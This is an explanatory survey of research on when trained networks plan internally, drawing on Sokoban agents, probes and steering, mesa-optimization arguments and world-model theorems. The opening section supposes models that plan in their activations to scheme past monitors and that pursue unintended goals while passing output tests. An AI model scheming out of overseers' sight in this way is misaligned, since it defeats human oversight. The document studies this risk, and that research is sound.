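# How narrow a task must be before trained models stop planning internally

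## What counts as internal planning, and what makes a task narrow?

A neural network can choose an action by responding to features of the current position or by working out what would happen next. In chess, a knight that attacks two valuable pieces at once (a "fork") usually wins material, so a network might rate any forking move highly just because it recognizes the pattern. A network that works out what happens next could reject a particular fork because the opponent can reply with checkmate. On most boards the two methods will give the same move, so it is hard to tell them apart from the moves alone.

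Engineers set up a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody chooses in advance which method the network will use, so researchers have to find it by studying the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. In some networks they have found what looks like planning, although no one built a planner in. Which tasks lead to this, and are some so limited that a network trained on them only needs to respond to the present position?

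The answer matters for safety because a monitor can read the reasoning a language model writes out, but not a plan that exists only in its activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that such hidden planning could allow models to scheme without alerting outside observers. The worry is greatest if training has also produced a goal that the developers did not intend, as in the theory of mesa-optimizers (trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on an objective they have learned). Such a model could pass every test of its outputs until its plan required it to behave differently. Some kinds of planning are more worrying than others. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from the winter 2022 cohort of an alignment research programme, singles out long-term planning as the ability that most raises the chance of a catastrophe, and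 that is far beyond planning three moves ahead in a puzzle.

### From rules of thumb to search

A heuristic is a rule that chooses an action from features of the current situation without working out the action's consequences. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as a domain-specific rule of thumb that works most of the time.

Suppose a robot is at a junction where one corridor goes left and the other goes right, and its charger is somewhere to the right. A network that simply turns the robot toward the charger is using a heuristic. It doesn't have to contain any information about where the corridors lead.

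A network can have a world model, meaning enough information to predict the results of an action, without using it to plan. For example, the activations of a robot's network might encode that the right-hand corridor ends at a locked door. The robot can still turn right and get stuck if the part of the network that controls the wheels never uses that information.

Look-ahead means using information about future moves or states to choose the present step. For example, a robot's network might represent "at the stairwell in two moves" in its activations, and this representation might push the robot left because in training the stairwell always came after a left turn. This is look-ahead but not internal planning, because the network hasn't assessed whether the stairwell is a good place to be. In internal planning, the network represents possible future steps in its activations, assesses them,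 and lets the result influence what it does now. For example, it might trace the right-hand route, register a locked door there as a failure, and turn the robot left.

Search means generating several possible courses of action and comparing or pruning them. The robot did not do that, since it considered one route and fell back on the only other exit. Search can also happen without internal planning, when it runs outside the network. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero searches through future positions in ordinary code and uses its network to rate them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) set that outer search aside and studied only the policy network, the part that takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move. They tested for look-ahead along a single line of play, but did not test whether the network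 compares several lines.

Two of these words are slippery in the literature. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) complains that "world model" covers everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a bare policy can count as containing one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", ask only that the network represent the current state of the world in some non-trivial way, with no ability to simulate actions. For Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, it is an approximation, with bounded error, of the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The second sense is the one that bears on planning, since a planner has to predict what its actions will do. (The two can disagree even on a trivial case. A table that lists the next board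 for every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves predicts perfectly, yet Li and colleagues decline to call it a model of the game.)

"Search" is harder to define. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, note that the clear cases of search all generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and refine the pool. But people rarely search like that. A chess player may look for threats that any good plan would have to deal with, without ever listing whole plans. A network that did something similar would also be searching, but a researcher who looked for candidate plans in its activations would find none.

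It is also unclear how sharp the line between heuristics and planning is. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who is probably relying on heuristics rather than running through variations. But years of running through variations shaped those heuristics, so the move approximates what a proper search would have found. The essay predicts that trained networks will similarly combine a messy set of heuristics with some search, and that the mixture will shift gradually as models get stronger. If that is right, planning may fade gradually as tasks get narrower rather than stop at a particular threshold.

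### Judging by behaviour or by mechanism

In the first large study of the subject, *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) proposed to recognise planning by its effects, without examining the inside of the network. They studied model-free agents, which learn from reward alone and have no built-in simulator or planning procedure. They looked for three effects. A planner should cope with new situations, because it can compute an answer where a memorised mapping would fail. It should learn from fairly little data, since the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every chess position. And it should do better when it has more time to compute. They defended this choice by asking whether a definition should exclude a network that copied a planner's decisions almost perfectly.

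Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went back to the mechanism. They take a plan to be a sequence of potential future actions, and set three conditions for calling an agent a planner:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning (training by reward) also required an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and accept any method of prediction.

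The behavioural tests can produce both false positives and false negatives. A large enough collection of learned heuristics might generalise well and even improve with extra thinking time, which Bush and colleagues give as their reason for looking beyond behaviour. A real planner can also fail the tests. Leela's policy network makes a single pass through its layers for each position, so it cannot be given extra thinking time. A narrow task might also produce a network that plans only within a small family of familiar puzzles. Such a network would do badly on unfamiliar puzzles and so fail the behavioural tests, even though it plans.

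The mechanistic definition misses plans that a network stores in a form nobody thought to look for. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They first tried to read a list of the agent's next ten actions out of its activations, which worked only a little better than reading the list off the board. They did far better at reading out the direction in which the agent would next enter each square or push a box off it. If they had tried only the list, they might well have concluded that the agent had no plan. The evaluation condition is also the hardest of the three to pin down. A route that appears in the activations and is then replaced by another looks like a rejected plan, but that is an interpretation. Still, the safety concern is about hidden computation, and only the mechanistic definition is about computation, so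 good behavioural results are a reason to look inside the network.

### Four measures of a narrow task

"Narrow" can mean several things, and a task that is narrow in one respect may be wide open in another.

One measure of a task's narrowness is the variety of situations it presents. Tic-tac-toe has a few thousand positions, so a network could store a reply to each. Guez and colleagues chose tasks at the other extreme, in which a program generates a new layout for every episode, so memorising which action goes with which picture does not help.

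A task's narrowness also depends on how many different goals it has. Sokoban has many layouts but only one goal, which is to get the boxes onto the targets. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. Their formal agents take both the situation and the goal as inputs. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, so the number of possible instructions soon becomes very large.

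A task also has a horizon, the number of steps between a choice and the consequence that matters for it. A thermostat that has to correct the temperature at the next reading has a horizon of one. In a maze, a wrong turn may become apparent only twenty steps later. Richens and colleagues use a related quantity, the depth of a goal, which counts the sub-goals that an agent must achieve in sequence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) treats depth as the horizon of reasoning that a goal requires. Depth differs slightly from the horizon defined here, because "reach the charger eventually" has a depth of one however many steps it takes.

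The last measure is whether mistakes can be undone. In an open grid with obstacles, a wrong turn adds a few steps. In Sokoban the player can push boxes but never pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle can't be solved. Guez and colleagues also used Boxworld, a game of coloured keys and locked boxes in which each key works only once, so opening the wrong box can make the game impossible to finish. They expected extra thinking time to matter most in tasks like these.

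Sokoban is narrow by the count of goals but broad by the other three measures, so we can't infer much about how narrow a model's training was from the fact that it was trained on a single game. There is also a theoretical reason to keep the measures separate, particularly horizon and variety. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) proposes a single number, the effective horizon, to measure how hard a task is to learn by reinforcement. This number predicts performance rather well, but it cannot capture generalisation, which is the use in one situation of actions that worked in similar ones.

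All four measures describe the task. The network's size, its depth in layers and the amount of computation it spends on each decision can change while the task stays the same. Guez and colleagues varied two of these by stacking more modules or running the same modules several times before each move. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves only upward from layer to layer. This limits how many sequential steps the network can compute for one output, as NicholasKees and janus point out, and some search procedures need more steps than the limit allows. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same small language tasks to models of five sizes and found that the largest succeeded far more reliably. A lack of planning in a small network on a narrow task is therefore weak evidence about the task, because the network may have been too small to plan on any task. A fair comparison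 keeps the network the same and changes only the task.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues used linear probes, the simplest kind. For each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never), their probe computes a score *w·g*, where *g* is the 32 numbers the agent holds for a given square and *w* is a list of 32 weights the probe learns for that answer. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Because a probe could solve the problem by itself, Bush and colleagues trained a second one on the raw picture of the board for comparison. Jenner and colleagues addressed the same problem with probes on an untrained copy of their network. If a probe does much better on the trained network's activations than in these comparisons, the activations contain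 the information.

The other methods interfere with the network while it runs.

Ablation sets part of a model's activity to zero to see what depends on it. Some researchers prefer to replace that activity with its average over many inputs, which Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) also count as ablation in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on a network that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and saved the activations, then ran it on a recording of rain and swapped in the saved values at a single component of the first block of layers. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. The swapped component must have carried information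 that the answer depended on.

Steering adds a chosen direction, such as a probe's weights, to a model's activations to change what they represent. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for the squares along a short path, which should make the agent represent those squares as ones it will not enter again. If the agent then takes a longer path, the representation was guiding its moves.

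Reading information from a network's activations is weaker evidence than changing them, because a network can contain information that it does not use. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a certain layer, this shows only that refusal is decodable there, since something in an earlier layer might cause both the pattern and the refusal. If altering the layer changes how often the model refuses, then the layer influences refusal, at least under the conditions of the test. Even a probe that predicts a model's later outputs does not show that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where a probe could probably predict the output many steps ahead although the task needs no planning.

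In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined language models' activations at the line break in rhyming couplets, before the models wrote the second line. In the largest model from each of three families, a probe could predict the upcoming rhyme from these activations. But when they patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme with any frequency. The other two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but took their rhyme from the last word of the first line.

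A successful intervention is not enough to show planning either. Hanna and Ameisen consider a model that continues the phrase "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may well represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the word "is" would have come next whatever the capital was. To count as planning on their definition, the representation of Austin would have to affect the words that lead up to "Austin".

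## Why might broader tasks produce planning?

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on it needs nothing more elaborate. Humans on the savanna, by contrast, kept meeting situations that no inherited rule covered. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use this contrast to argue that varied tasks favour networks that search, which they call mesa-optimizers. Their argument is theoretical, without experiments, and they wrote that the conditions for mesa-optimizers are "very poorly understood".

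The argument is about mesa-optimization, which is a bit more specific than internal planning because a mesa-optimizer has to search. The robot that traced one route and turned back at the locked door planned without searching, so it wasn't a mesa-optimizer. If the argument works, it therefore establishes more than planning, and if it fails, planning might still arise in a weaker form.

### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

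Most ways of behaving in an environment do badly, so something has to select the few that do well. Hubinger and colleagues measure this selection in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They hypothesise that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can provide these bits in advance by adjusting the network until it contains good rules, or the network can provide them itself by searching after it receives the situation as input.

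Training has to prepare for every situation, while a searching network only has to deal with the current one. To show why this matters, Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model. Suppose there are *N* situations and each needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a network that can supply *x* bits of search in each situation costs *f(x)* of them, and training spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then receives

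(*P* − *f(x)*)/*N* + *x*

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose training has 1,000 bits to allocate, and a search procedure takes 400 bits to build and adds 20 bits in each situation. With 10 situations, pure tuning gives each one 100 bits, while building the search procedure gives each 60 + 20 = 80, so pure tuning is better. With 100 situations, pure tuning gives each 10 bits, while building the search procedure gives each 6 + 20 = 26. The two are equal at 20 situations, where building the search procedure uses 400/20 = 20 bits per situation, the same number it adds.

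In this model, a task can be too narrow for search to be worthwhile. As *N* grows, search should appear abruptly if *f* is such that even a little search needs a lot of machinery, and gradually if a little search needs only a little. Hubinger and colleagues don't estimate *f* for any real network, so we can't use the model to find how broad a task must be before search becomes worthwhile.

The assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy strongly favors search. In chess, the rule against leaving your queen undefended holds in millions of positions, so tuning for one position carries over to others and the effective *N* is far smaller than the number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues concede that *N* is vague, since an environment can have the same broad features everywhere but random details. They also assume that the effort needed to build a search procedure hardly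 depends on *N*, because search is a general algorithm that is much the same in every environment. The network's computing power also limits *x*.

They expected only some tasks to produce search. They noted that developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, which favours doing the work in advance and storing the results as finely tuned heuristics. But they thought this approach was already failing for Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs relied on a tree search that programmers had written by hand. They guessed that a plain network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like a tree search.

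### Compression and limited capacity

Search can also be useful when there is little variety, because it is a compact way to specify complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network on one long, complicated maze. A general method for finding a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in this one. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve all mazes, even though it was trained on only one.

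This suggests that narrowing a task may not prevent planning. The single maze has no variety and only one goal, and search is favored only because the solution is long. By the same reasoning, a classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from compression, because noise has no structure that a short program could exploit. So the length and regularity of the solution matter as well as the number of situations.

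Increasing a network's capacity has two opposite effects on whether it learns to search. A larger network can represent more algorithms, which are more likely to include some form of search. But a small network can't store a long list of special rules, so training favours compact procedures, such as search, that perform well in limited space. Hubinger and colleagues don't say which effect is stronger. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, however large it is.

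Several other features of training could tip the balance:

- A network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to search.
- A penalty on running time should favour heuristics worked out in advance.
- Search code that programmers build in around the network reduces the benefit of learning to search inside it.
- Tasks that involve predicting people may encourage search, since people often choose by comparing options and a network that models this could reuse the machinery for its own choices.

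Even if a network that searches would perform best, training may never produce it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps. A search procedure may be useless until much of it is in place, in which case no series of small improvements would lead to it.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping each system's task highly restricted, because they link variety to search. That would not help in a case like the single maze, where a preference for short programs, rather than variety, favors search.

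### Does training favour short programs?

Critics of the compression argument object that a short program can take a long time to run. NicholasKees and janus compare a book of chess openings with a much shorter program that finds the same moves by searching. The program takes up less space but needs far more computation per move, and a network has a fixed amount of computation for each output.

Search may not be compact in a transformer. The layers do not share weights, so the model must learn a repeated procedure, such as judging how good a position is, separately in each layer that uses it. A programmer would write that procedure once and call it in a loop, but a transformer's description grows with every repetition, which removes much of the advantage that the compression argument relies on.

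johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that critics had too crude a picture of search. If search means listing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, it is indeed wasteful. But someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't list trips. A full calendar is the tightest constraint, so they find a free slot first and then choose a shop near wherever they will be at that time.

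Search can be made general. If a maze had no walls, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line, so the straight-line distance can serve as a heuristic for choosing which corridor to explore first. Ignoring some constraints produces useful heuristics for many different problems, so a network would not need a new set for every goal. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle contains a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and one procedure that accepts any destination can find both. So even a network trained toward a single goal could benefit from a search procedure that works for many.

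Ivan Vendrov had argued that gradient descent does not select for search. In a comment on johnswentworth's essay, Vendrov accepted that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A*, a path-finding algorithm that uses estimated distances to decide where to look next. But Vendrov thought the point about smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. Vendrov also still rejected the compression argument, because weight decay (a penalty on large weights) favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short programs.

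The essay argues that training favours compact policies because a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network produce it and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov objected that it should then be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, whereas in 2022 performance collapsed after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that half the parameters being free would already be a lot, and that the free directions might be combinations of parameters, which can't simply be deleted. Bushnaq also had unpublished mathematics suggesting that training favours networks with fewer independent features. Vendrov agreed that a proof linking small weights to short programs would change the argument, but the exchange ended without one.

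Thane Ruthenis made a simpler argument that does not depend on compactness. An agent in the real world often faces problems unlike any it has met before, so it can't have memorised the answers. If failure is fatal, selection directly favours agents that can work out new solutions. This supports the link between breadth and planning, but it also suggests the link should be weak when a network keeps meeting the same few situations in training and in use, because the network is then under no such pressure.

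A network may use both heuristics and search. NicholasKees and janus allow that transformers might use only "a giant bag of heuristics", but efficient search also needs heuristics to guide it and benefits from storing answers to common problems. A network that searches would therefore contain many rules and remembered answers, and might search only when none of these apply. That would fit the mixture that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts, and it would make the network's behaviour on familiar problems a poor guide to whether it can plan.

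### What success at many goals requires

None of these arguments proves that broad competence needs any particular machinery. Richens and colleagues did prove a result of this kind, but for world models rather than search. They describe a goal-following agent's capability with two numbers. The goal depth *n* is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle. The failure rate *δ* is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The same limit applies to every goal up to depth *n*.

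Their first theorem is that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate of every transition probability in its environment. If *P* is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability *P*. The robot is told to either press a left button and then have the door open at most *k* times in 50 pushes, or press a right button and then have it open more than *k* times. A capable robot has to press the button for the more likely outcome. If *P* is 0.5, it should press right when *k* is 10 and left when *k* is 40. By raising *k* one step at a time and noting where the robot switches buttons, an observer who knows nothing about the door can work out that it opens about half the time.

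Each push uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the outcome, and the button adds one more. So 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth *n* | Pushes | Largest possible error | Range of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none complete | 0.75 | 0 to 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

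The first limit is uninformative, because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The last is close to the uncertainty that remains after watching the door for 50 pushes, so we can learn about as much from the agent's choices as from watching the door directly. A higher failure rate makes the estimate worse, but deeper goals can always make up for it as long as *δ* is below 1. But for rare events, an error that is small in absolute terms can still be much larger than the probability itself, so the agent may never have to learn them.

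The second theorem concerns myopic agents, which are optimal for goals they must achieve with their next action but may be useless at longer ones. Nobody can recover an informative limit on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. To get through the door with its next action, the robot only needs to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It will push whether the chances are 90% against 10% or 51% against 49%, so its choice doesn't reveal which is true. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that a task can be narrow enough to make a world model unnecessary, where "narrow" means that the task has a short horizon.

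### Weaker agents and partial models

The first theorem applies only to agents that are competent at every goal up to depth *n*, never act at random, and observe the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* relaxes all three conditions.

Agents that act partly at random still reveal a world model if their failure rate is below one half. Above that, an agent could choose its button by tossing a coin, and an observer would learn nothing from its choice. The guarantee is weaker for these partly random agents. With 50 pushes, *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to about 0.12.

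The new proof also works for a less general agent. In the original proof, every order in which the door could open and stay shut counts as a separate way to succeed, and there are about 126 trillion orders for 25 openings in 50 pushes. The new proof uses goals with two alternatives, such as having the door open three times in a row or stay shut five times in a row. The error shrinks faster as goals get deeper, in proportion to log *n*/*n* instead of 1/√*n*.

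Real agents, however, do better on some goals than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state alone will exceed any fixed failure rate once the goals are deep enough. They therefore analyse each transition separately. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on whether the door opens, its choices imply an accurate model of the door, but imply nothing about the rest of the building. For transitions where the agent performs badly, they show that a false model of the environment can explain its behaviour just as well as the true one.

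Lu and colleagues illustrated this in a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door at transitions their method certified the agent had modelled accurately, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. They built this agent to plan with A* over an estimated map, so the experiment can't show whether training produces planning. But it shows that an agent with one planning method can perform well or badly depending on which part of its world model a task needs. A narrow task might similarly leave a network with an accurate model of only a few critical steps.

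### From a world model to planning

The theorems don't show that an agent with many distant goals has to plan, because they apply to any policy, whatever produces it. For example, the policy could be a huge table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. An observer could extract the transition probabilities from the table by offering bets, yet the table never represents or assesses a future step. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

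No network could store such a table. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are more than 10¹²⁰ goals with two alternatives and a depth of two. A network competent at all of them would need a compact procedure, so Hubinger and colleagues' argument about limited capacity applies again. But a compact procedure need not be a search. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on johnswentworth's essay, gives the example of fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix. This method finds the best answer to any problem of that type directly, without generating or comparing candidates.

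The goals in the proofs need even less than that. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that an agent can achieve them by choosing the right first action and then moving mostly at random, because it has unlimited time to get back to the door. The agent only has to reason about which option is more likely to succeed. The paper adds that the result might no longer hold if slow success counted for less. So "depth" in these theorems can mean 50 repetitions of one push rather than a plan with 101 distinct steps.

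The theorem about myopic agents shows that choosing optimally for immediate outcomes neither requires nor reveals a world model. This doesn't rule out planning, because a network could still have learned a world model for other reasons. An observer would have to examine its activations to find out.

The theorems also do not cover many of the tasks on which researchers have looked for planning. They apply only to an agent that accepts many different goals, in an environment where every state can be reached from every other. Sokoban has a single goal, and some mistakes cannot be undone unless restarting the puzzle counts as a move. Hubinger and colleagues' argument does apply to Sokoban, because the layouts are varied and the solutions are long. If a network trained only on Sokoban plans, then planning does not require many goals, and limiting a system to one goal will not reliably prevent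 it.

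## Does training on one puzzle game produce planning?

The most detailed evidence of internal planning comes from networks trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player has to push every box in a small warehouse onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes.

Some mistakes are permanent because the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box in a corner is stuck, since the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. A box against a straight wall can only slide along it, so if there is no target beside that wall, the level is usually lost. A box can also block a corridor that the player needs to reach the other boxes. Pushing a box toward the nearest target may therefore make the level unsolvable, and this may not become apparent until many moves later.

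Each level that Guez and colleagues released has four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight playable area. The game and the goal are always the same, but the training set has 900,000 layouts and the median solution takes 30 moves.

### A network that computes several times per move

Guez and colleagues investigated whether a network with no built-in planning procedure would learn to plan. Their main design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), stores numbers in a grid matching the board's layout. Each square has 32 numbers in each of three layers, and each update changes them according to the numbers on that square and its neighbours. Information therefore spreads roughly one square at a time, although a shortcut passes averages and maximum values across the whole board.

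In the version that worked best, the network runs its three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. The network also keeps its internal state from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished computation. The copy that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* has 1.29 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

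The agent gains points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level, and loses a little with every move. Guez and colleagues compared it with other networks on levels that none of them had trained on:

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (many layers, no memory) | None | 14% | 96% |
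| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM (memory, but no grid) | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Arranged as a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Imitates a planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The networks with built-in planning structure did worse than most of the general-purpose ones. But the DRC's design also suits the puzzle, because its memory cells form a grid and the puzzle is played on one. The LSTM, which had memory but no grid, failed to solve about a quarter of the levels.

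The DRC also performed well on unfamiliar levels. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one tick.

A more direct test of planning is to give the network extra time. In a thinking step, researchers make the agent stand still while its network keeps computing. The board doesn't change, so the network gets no new information. With up to ten thinking steps at the start, DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels (those a weaker trained network had failed ten times). An LSTM without the grid did not improve. Both networks played the same game, so the game alone does not determine whether a network will use extra time.

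Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7% with six thinking steps. Without the extra time, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early on the levels that it could solve only with that time. It also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every move reduced its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five moves of a level, and six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early ones. The researchers then replaced individual circles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 moves or more. Training seems to have rewarded walking in circles because this gave the network more time to compute before a push it could not undo.

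### Reading the plan and changing it

Heuristics might also benefit from extra time, so Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They used probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as an option for each. Both depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could label the squares only after each episode ended. The probes did much better on the network's activations than on the picture of the board. A probe given only one square's activations did almost as well as one that was also given those of the neighbouring squares, so the network apparently stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from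 boxes to targets.

Some of these routes changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the arrows at first led a box down a corridor to a nearby target. That push would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the square it needed to stand on next. Over the following ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the network evaluating and rejecting its plan. But they chose such examples by hand, so this is weaker evidence than their measurements over many levels.

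In one measurement, researchers held the agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' readings became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did. The board stayed the same throughout, so the improvement had to come from the network's own computation.

The researchers then used steering to change the agent's plan. They built two kinds of level with a short route and a long one, and made 200 levels of each kind (25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections). In one kind, the agent chose its own path to the boxes, and in the other it chose a route for a box. It normally took the short route. The steering marked the squares of the short route as "never" and pointed the first square of the long route along that route.

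| What the researchers redirected | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These figures are for the third layer, where steering worked best. Results from the random directions varied widely for the agent's path, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so the comparison for the box is more reliable. Either way, the agent followed the altered plan over many moves, which a passive record of its intentions would not explain.

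The levels were simple, however. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a similar intervention on the hardest standard levels, changing the direction in which the network planned to push a box. The agent followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases, and many of the failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% if success with any alternative direction counted. The plan seems to consist mainly of routes for the boxes, with the agent's own movements chosen to fit those routes.

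AI research agents have since reached some of the same conclusions. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of these AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed internal plans. Without web access, the teams recovered an average of 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings. They were better at finding representations of future moves than at changing the Sokoban agent's behaviour, and they missed that its plans grow from both ends. The replication isn't fully independent, because Chung worked on both studies and the language models may have encountered the original paper in training.

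### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is a map of one of those numbers across the board. The three layers have 96 channels, and 59 store routes. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right from that square. Some of these path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others reach up to about 50, so the network can plan two different pushes from the same square at different times.

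To test these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The network depends heavily on its stored routes, although the other channels also contribute.

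An invented level with one box shows how the network builds a route. P is the player, B the box, T the target and # a wall. Walls also surround the level.

```
     a  b  c  d  e
1    .  .  .  .  .
2    .  P  B  .  .
3    .  .  .  #  #
4    .  .  .  .  T
```

The player has to push the box down from c2 to c4 and then right to the target at e4. Pushing it right along the second row to e2 would trap it in a corner permanently, though that route looks just as promising at first.

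The network starts its paths from both the boxes and the targets. Some of its weights respond to these in the board image and activate path channels near them. At c2, where the box is, the "right" and "down" channels both become active. The "right" channel also becomes active at d4, because pushing a box right from there would put it on the target.

Other weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then extend these fragments by copying an active value to the next square along the route. "Right" spreads from c2 to d2, and "down" spreads from c2 to c3. The route from the target grows backward, from d4 to c4. Another set of weights lets a route turn, so "down" at c3 can connect with "right" at c4. Because these weights are weaker, a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.

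The upper route runs into walls to the right of e2 and below it. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the extension weights carry negative values along a route just as they carry positive ones. The negative value spreads back from e2 through d2 to the box and weakens "right" at c2.

Different directions at the same square also suppress one another. Once "right" has weakened, "down" at c2 suppresses it completely. Other channels turn the box's route into a path for the player, who walks to c1 and pushes the box down. In the real network, several channels represent each direction and these processes all overlap, so the stages are less distinct than described here.

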